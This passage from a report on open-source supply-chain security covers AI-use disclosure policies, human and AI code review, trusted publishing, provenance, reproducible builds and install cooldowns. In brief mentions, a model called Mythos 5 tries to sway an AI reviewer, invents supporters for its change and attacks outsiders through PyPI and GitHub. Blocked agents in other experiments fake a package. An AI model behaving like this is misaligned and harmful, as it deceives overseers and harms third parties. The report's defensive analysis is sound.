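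SymPy, a Python library for algebra, had mixed early results when it asked contributors to disclose their use of AI. In the discussion of j-bowhay's *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*, a SymPy developer reported that most pull requests soon included a statement about AI, but that contributors often understated how much they had used AI. One claimed to have written all the code and tests by hand, though the tests were plainly AI-written. When the developer pointed this out, the contributor deleted their GitHub account.

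Contributors to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, still liked the idea. One attraction for j-bowhay was being able to point to a written policy when closing a pull request, instead of explaining the decision each time. A policy helps in this way even if contributors don't read it.

Vague policy wording makes disclosure less useful even when people are honest. Hora and Robbes found that policies often ask for disclosure only if AI made a "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" contribution, without defining these words. Four projects explicitly did not require disclosure. One of them, the database ClickHouse, regards AI as an ordinary tool like a keyboard.

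Other projects limit how many pull requests people can submit. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of people submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. DataFusion responded by limiting how many pull requests a contributor can have open.

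*OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) suggests similar limits for outside contributions to PyTorch. It advises maintainers to give each new contributor one chance and to close unwanted changes with a brief explanation. If a change is good but needs small repairs, the maintainer should take it over and let an agent finish it.

### Rules that save time and rules that improve security

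Projects adopted most of these rules to protect reviewers' time. Some also make attacks harder, but only a few were written for that purpose.

| Rule | Example | Stated purpose | Likely effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on open pull requests | DataFusion | Save time | Frees time for careful review, but an attacker may need only one change |
| Agreement before large batches | PyTorch | Save time | Little direct effect |
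| Disclosure of AI use | LLVM | Help reviewers | None if the attacker lies |
| A person understands and answers for the code | PyTorch, LLVM | Quality and time | Helps to stop careless use of agents, but not a dishonest person |
| Owner has time to object | PyTorch (planned) | Prevent rushed changes | Adds a second person, unless the owner is the attacker |
| Original author can't edit a pull request that a maintainer has taken over | ezyang | Security | Keeps the author from altering code that the maintainer has read |
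| AI works only on approved material | ezyang | Security | Reduces outsiders' influence over the project's agent |

The project can enforce the last two rules itself, so they work whether or not the contributor is honest. The other rules mostly rely on what contributors say about themselves. These rules can remove much careless work, but someone who intends harm can give the expected answers.

A time-saving rule can also weaken security. Yang argues that if a project needs only one maintainer to approve an outside change, it should not ask for a second approval when that maintainer takes over the change. The same person then judges the outsider's idea, directs the agent that finishes it and approves the result. This is reasonable for a small repair, but it means one less chance for someone else to notice a problem.

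### How well reviewers catch flaws

Written rules don't ensure that anyone reads the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that more than two thirds of pull requests with an AI co-author came from people who had not previously owned any of the code. Maintainers merged about 80% of these newcomers' pull requests without explicit review. Reviewers gave newcomers the most feedback among contributors who worked without AI, but the least among those who used it.

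Maintainers may have read some of these changes without commenting. Even so, it is worrying that newcomers who use AI get the least visible attention. Reviewers know the least about these contributors, who may also know the least about the code.

A reviewer who reads a change may still miss a flaw. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers tested this by sending the Linux kernel's maintainers deliberately flawed changes presented as ordinary repairs, the "hypocrite commits" mentioned in the first section. The maintainers had not agreed to take part and objected to being experimented on. The dispute became public in April 2021, and the researchers withdrew their paper that month. The test involved only a handful of changes, too few to estimate how often reviewers catch sabotage.

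The dispute points to a lasting difficulty in testing reviewers. Those who know about a test will probably look harder than usual, but testing them without their knowledge wastes their time and abuses their trust. One compromise would be for maintainers to agree that they may receive test changes sometime in the coming year, with a trusted colleague ready to stop any they approve from being merged.

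AI reviewers are easier to test, and projects already use them widely. Trębacz reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's AI reviewer checks every pull request inside the company. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent. GitHub's Copilot reviewer has done more than 60 million reviews.

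The figures companies publish usually measure use or satisfaction. At OpenAI, 80% of the reactions to the AI reviewer's work were positive. This suggests that developers find most of its comments useful and that it doesn't raise too many false alarms. The figure doesn't show how many flaws the reviewer misses, because developers can't react to a comment it never made. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely too heavily on the reviewer and models may learn to satisfy its checks without writing better code.

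Meta's paper reports that experts examined every serious failure caused by a change that RADAR had reviewed. An unclearly worded footnote suggests they concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, replacing human reviewers did little harm in these cases. But the experts were judging in hindsight what a colleague would have noticed. The failures also all came from changes that had looked safe, so the finding doesn't show that people would miss flaws in riskier code just as often.

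Whoever writes a change can try to influence an AI reviewer by addressing it directly, a weakness that human reviewers share only in part. Mythos 5 tried to influence an AI reviewer it expected in several runs of the UK AI Security Institute's test. PyTorch defends against one form of this by instructing its AI reviewer to ignore notices about its time limit that appear inside the pull request. An AI reviewer is safest when used in addition to a human one, because an attacker then has to get past both.

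The student in that test settled the question by running the code as well as reading it. Few maintainers have time to do both for every pull request, so a project has to decide which changes to run.

### Whether trust in the author can replace reading

RADAR's approvals in PyTorch are "predicated on trust of the author", according to the playbook. This is partly justified, because maintainers can't read everything closely and it makes sense to spend their time on strangers' work and risky changes. A maintainer with approval rights over a file has usually shown good judgement for years, and that record is a fair guide to how often they will make honest mistakes.

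A contributor's record is a much poorer guide to sabotage, because an attacker can build a good one on purpose. Jia Tan had earned the right to merge changes to xz long before making any malicious ones. By the end, Jia Tan would have met the main condition PyTorch set for automatic approval, which is having approval rights over the changed files.

The xz case shows that trust in the author should not determine whether anyone reads the code, but it doesn't prove that GreenLight would let a similar attack through. GreenLight also uses a risk score and an AI reviewer, either of which might have sent Jia Tan's changes to a person. PyTorch has many active maintainers, while xz had one exhausted volunteer. One necessary part of the xz backdoor was only in the released packages, so reviewing pull requests would not have found that part.

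Trust in a maintainer also extends to people and tools the maintainer may not control, such as a thief using their account or a coding agent working for them. The attackers who hijacked LiteLLM had very likely taken over its author's accounts. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the line between human and AI authorship is blurred, because employees may use AI to write changes that RADAR counts as human. At PyTorch, where AI writes many of the pull requests, one AI model may now write a maintainer's change and another may approve it. The playbook still requires the maintainer to read the change, but GreenLight may remove the second person who would have noticed if the maintainer hadn't read it.

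An employer such as Meta knows who its employees are and can dismiss or sue them. Open-source projects lack these protections, so they have to look for other signs of good faith.

Lamb used to feel that he owed every contributor a review, because anyone who had learned enough to write a change had shown commitment to the project. Writing a change with an agent takes much less effort, so he now gives priority to people who use the software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. When a newcomer sent AI-written code, respondents cared more about whether the person took part in the review than about reputation alone. They also wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fitted the project, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged.

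Projects can also require someone to vouch for new contributors. According to *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, the terminal program Ghostty now does this for first-time contributors, whose pull requests must also address a problem that the maintainers have already accepted as worth solving.

These signs help separate serious contributors from careless ones, but Jia Tan showed nearly all of them. Mythos 5 imitated several within a few days by joining the discussion and inventing people to support its change. A personal vouch is harder to fake if the maintainers know the person giving it, so a project should not accept vouches from new accounts.

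A project that lets trusted authors merge changes without human review could still have people read a random sample afterwards. Suppose an attacker makes eight malicious changes, as Jia Tan did, and a person who reads one always recognises it. Reading 5% of the automatically approved changes would give about a 34% chance of catching at least one of the eight (1 − 0.95⁸), and reading 20% would give about an 83% chance. Real reviewers will miss some, so the true chances are lower. But the attacker could not know which changes somebody would read, and a long record of good work would not reduce the chance of being caught.

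## Checks on packages, builds and installation

Code review could not have stopped the malicious LiteLLM releases, because they bypassed the project's source code. Other checks apply later, when a project builds a package, a registry publishes it or a user installs it. Most establish where a file came from or whether it has changed, and only a few examine what the code does.

### Pinned versions and file hashes

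The checksums, or hashes, in a lock file are short strings calculated from the contents of each package file. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash. At each later installation, the installer recalculates the hash and rejects any file whose hash doesn't match the one in the lock file.

A match proves that the user is getting the same file as before, but not that the file was harmless. If a developer updates the lock file while a malicious release is available, the malicious file becomes the expected one.

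Recording only a package's version number gives less protection than recording its hashes as well. Until July 2026, PyPI accepted new files for old releases, so a user who had pinned only the version might have received a malicious file added later. Hashes would have prevented this. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this gap. It had hesitated to close the gap because some projects add files to old releases to support new versions of Python, but it found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done this for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

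The tools in a project's build system need pinning too. Projects often refer to a tool by a tag, a label that the tool's owner or an attacker with the owner's access can move to different code. PyPI recommends using the hash of a specific commit instead.

Lock files are too long to check by eye. Willison (2026) ran the new lock command in pip 26.1 on two packages and got a 519-line file, because the file also listed all their dependencies.

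### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing spares a project from storing long-lived credentials like those stolen from LiteLLM. PyPI describes how it works:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and which workflow, or automated series of build steps, may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, the build service issues a signed token that identifies the repository and workflow.
3. PyPI compares this token with the maintainer's settings. If they match, it returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.
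4. The workflow uses the upload token to publish the package.

With trusted publishing, a stolen upload token is usable for only minutes. PyPI reports that more than 50,000 of its projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025.

PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for trusted publishing warns that an insecure workflow can be equivalent to a stolen credential. By default, anyone who can commit to a repository without approval can change its publishing workflow. That includes a coding agent with write access, even if it has no access to a token. PyPI suggests requiring a person to approve each release and running the upload in a job that does nothing else.

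npm has offered trusted publishing since July 2025. In undated guidance, the OpenJS Foundation called it the future but "not yet ready for adoption in critical projects". One reason was that people with direct access to a package could still publish with an ordinary token. Another was that an attacker who took over an account could simply turn trusted publishing off.

npm has since added staged publishing, in which the workflow uploads a release but a maintainer must approve it with a second login factor before users can install it. A project can now limit its workflow to staging releases, according to npm. This protects users if an attacker or an agent gains control of the workflow, provided that the maintainer looks at the release before approving it.

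### Provenance and the SLSA levels

Trusted publishing also makes it easy to attach an attestation, the signed record of a package's origin. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, an attestation in SLSA's format contains the repository and commit, the workflow, how the build ran, and the date the record entered a public log.

SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to falsify this record:

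- **Level 1:** A record exists, but whoever ran the build could have made it up.
- **Level 2:** The build runs on a hosted service, which signs the record itself.
- **Level 3:** The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the project's build steps.

These levels don't rate the code itself, so even a package with a backdoor can reach level 3. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for attestations, an attestation shows where a package came from, but "not whether you should trust it".

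In 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, an image recognition package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains that two came through the project's own workflow, while the attackers uploaded the other two with a token that the project had not revoked. The token uploads lacked the attestations that earlier releases had, so a user who compared them with those releases could have noticed. This comparison would not have exposed the two versions that came through the workflow.

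Attacks through a project's own workflow have become more common. Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' trusted publishers. *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*, a blog post by the vendor getcommit.dev, reports that in May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, all with valid attestations.

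An attestation also helps only if somebody checks it. Python's *PEP 740*, the standard for attestations on PyPI, makes no recommendation on whether uploads must have them or whether pip should verify them. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has had an optional setting that refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than an earlier release's. Santos-Grueiro tested the setting on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17 of them, all from packages that had published such evidence before. For 15 of the 17, the attackers had enough access to avoid detection by adding evidence of their own.

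The setting also blocks legitimate releases. It prevented the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single release of the semver package. A maintainer had published that release by hand in 2023 to fix a vulnerability, without the attestation that a recent release had. Nearly a thousand projects that use the setting have made an exception for the semver release.

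### How many packages have provenance

In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found attestations or similar records for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. The share is much higher among heavily used packages. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of regularly updated npm packages, 51.4% of the popular ones had signed provenance, compared with 25.9% of those chosen at random.

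These figures do not separate machine learning packages from the rest, and neither does Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, which tracks attestations for the 360 most-downloaded packages on PyPI, so it is unclear how many of the leading machine learning packages publish provenance. Among the hijacked AI packages, Ultralytics had attestations before its attack, but LiteLLM and the last genuine release of Microsoft's agent-framework had none.

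### Whether provenance records AI authorship

Standard SLSA provenance does not record whether a person or an AI model wrote the code. Some projects record this in commit messages, as LLVM does with its "Assisted-by" line. Provenance identifies the commit a package was built from, so a user could in principle trace the package back to these labels. But the labels are voluntary, and many contributors leave them out.

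A reliable label on AI-written code would mainly help maintainers find the code a model had written after researchers discovered that the model often omitted a particular security check. The label would reveal little about whether a given package is safe, since both people and AI models write vulnerable code.

### Rebuilding a package to compare it

If a build is reproducible, anyone who rebuilds the package from its public source gets an identical file. A mismatch may mean that someone changed the package between source and release, as in the xz attack.

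To do this for a package from a registry, the checker first has to work out which commit, tools and settings the maintainer used. Solarin and colleagues automated the process and tried it on 34,005 packages. They counted a match if the contents were the same or differed only in parts that do not run, such as documentation. The table shows their results for packages without provenance. The last column is the product of the two before it.

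| Registry | Rebuilt successfully | Matched, of those rebuilt | Matched, of all tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

Even these figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers left out packages with no link to a public repository. In a comparison on 600 widely used packages, Solarin and colleagues' program verified 55%, while Google's OSS Rebuild, an existing service with the same purpose, verified 26%. Neither could verify the other 39% of the packages.

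Packages with compiled parts matched far less often than pure Python packages. This is a serious limitation for machine learning because PyTorch and many packages built on it contain compiled code.

Mismatches between a package and its rebuild usually have non-malicious causes. In one case, the maintainer used version 3.2.3 of a build tool and the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated slightly different files. For the same set of packages, knowing the commit recorded in the provenance raised the share of matches by only 3.6 percentage points at most.

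An installer can't simply reject every package that fails to match, because so many legitimate packages fail too. The malicious versions of LiteLLM and agent-framework had no corresponding source release, but legitimate packages also fail to rebuild mainly because the right commit can't be found. The check would be more useful for a project whose earlier releases had all matched, because a sudden failure would stand out.

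### Waiting before installing a new release

The simplest protection against hijacked releases is to wait before installing any new release. Suppose a registry removes a malicious release after 90 minutes, and 1,000 build servers each install the latest version once a day, at random times. About 63 of them (90 ÷ 1,440 = 6.25%) would install the malicious release, but none would if they all ignored releases less than a day old.

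Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. If nobody examined the release until the servers started to install it a day later, and someone noticed the malware 90 minutes after that, the same number of servers would install it, just one day later. Waiting protects the servers because security companies scan new packages immediately, as SafeDep did with agent-framework. In the LiteLLM attack, by contrast, FutureSearch found the malware after installing the release without waiting, and its discovery helped to protect users who had waited.

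The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. Waiting did better than the provenance check and requires nothing from the package's maintainers. But the sample contains only attacks that people discovered, which over-represents short-lived ones. The malicious versions of xz were public for almost five weeks, so a seven-day wait would not have stopped them.

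Several tools now offer a waiting period:

| Tool | Waiting period | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm 11 | 1 day | Yes, since April 2026 |
| Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates | 3 days | Yes, since July 2026 |
| npm | Chosen by the user | No |
| pip and uv (Python) | Chosen by the user | No |

pnpm's default is less strict than it looks, because it accepts a newer release if no older one meets the program's requirements. It becomes strict only when the user sets the period explicitly. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* justifies Dependabot's three days with a review of 21 attacks between 2018 and 2026, most of which a wait could have filtered out.

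Waiting also delays fixes, so Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Users of pip and uv have to make such exceptions themselves. They can switch off the wait for a single installation, and so can a coding agent that is free to run any command. To make sure its agents wait, a company could enforce the delay in an internal copy of the registry.

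### Scanning and running packages

Waiting periods depend on scanning. PyPI received more than 2,800 malware reports in the year to its 2026 conference update, according to Larson. PyPI does most of its malware checks after publication. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that npm maintainers can approve a staged release only after a malware scan has finished.

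A scanner can read a package's code or run the package in isolation and watch what it does. Running it may reveal behaviour that is hard to see in the code, but only if the scanner triggers that behaviour. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this problem by testing each package the way a particular program uses it. An AI model writes a short test that calls the same package functions as the program. The test runs in a sandbox with the new version of the package and, where possible, an earlier one. Preflight reports new behaviour, such as contacting an unfamiliar server or starting another program.

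The researchers tested Preflight on packages from four real attacks. For Ultralytics and ctx, another Python package, it found the malicious behaviour when the test called the package's functions, but not when the test only loaded the package. For LiteLLM, it gave a warning for a program that used the package's server, but not for one that only sent requests to AI models, because the second program never reached the malicious code in the version tested. The lack of a warning was reasonable for that program, but would be dangerously misleading as a judgement on the whole package.

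The fourth detection, of Microsoft's durabletask, is weaker than it appears. Preflight labels a package malicious if it finds at least two critical signs. It counted three network addresses, but two belonged to the test environment. Without them, the verdict would have been only "suspicious".

Preflight raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages, most of them related to AI or data. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about six false alarms for a program with 200 dependencies.

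Installers can also give malicious code fewer chances to run. For years, npm ran any installation scripts specified in a package. Version 12, released in July 2026, runs them only if the user allows it, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced in June. pnpm had made the same change 18 months earlier, according to Robert. Malicious code elsewhere in a package can still run when a program uses the package.

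### Limiting what agents can reach

All these checks can fail, so it also matters what a malicious package or a misbehaving agent can access. An agent fixing a bug needs to read the code, edit a branch, run tests and download packages, but it does not need publishing credentials, keys to unrelated services, or permission to merge its own work. A useful rule from PyPI's advice on trusted publishing is that code you would not trust with a publishing token should not be able to start the publishing workflow.

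The malicious torchtriton package would have had little to steal in a temporary environment without any keys. If the machine could connect only to approved sites, any data the package collected would probably not have reached the attacker.

A list of approved sites may not be enough, however, because coding agents often need PyPI and GitHub, the two sites through which Claude Mythos 5 carried out its attacks. Permission to download from these sites should therefore not include permission to publish on them. A company can give its agents an internal copy of PyPI that accepts no uploads, and GitHub credentials that work only for the company's own repositories.

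Restrictions can also cause problems, because an agent that can't finish its task by permitted means may fake a package, as in Matter's experiments, or attack outsiders, as Mythos 5 did. An agent with limited access should have a clear way to stop and report that it is stuck, and the limits should be enforced technically so that it cannot reason its way around them.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

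From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. These include taking due care when choosing outside components, including open-source ones, and keeping a list of the components in each product.

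The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but they do not face fines. The Act does not specifically require signed provenance or reproducible builds.
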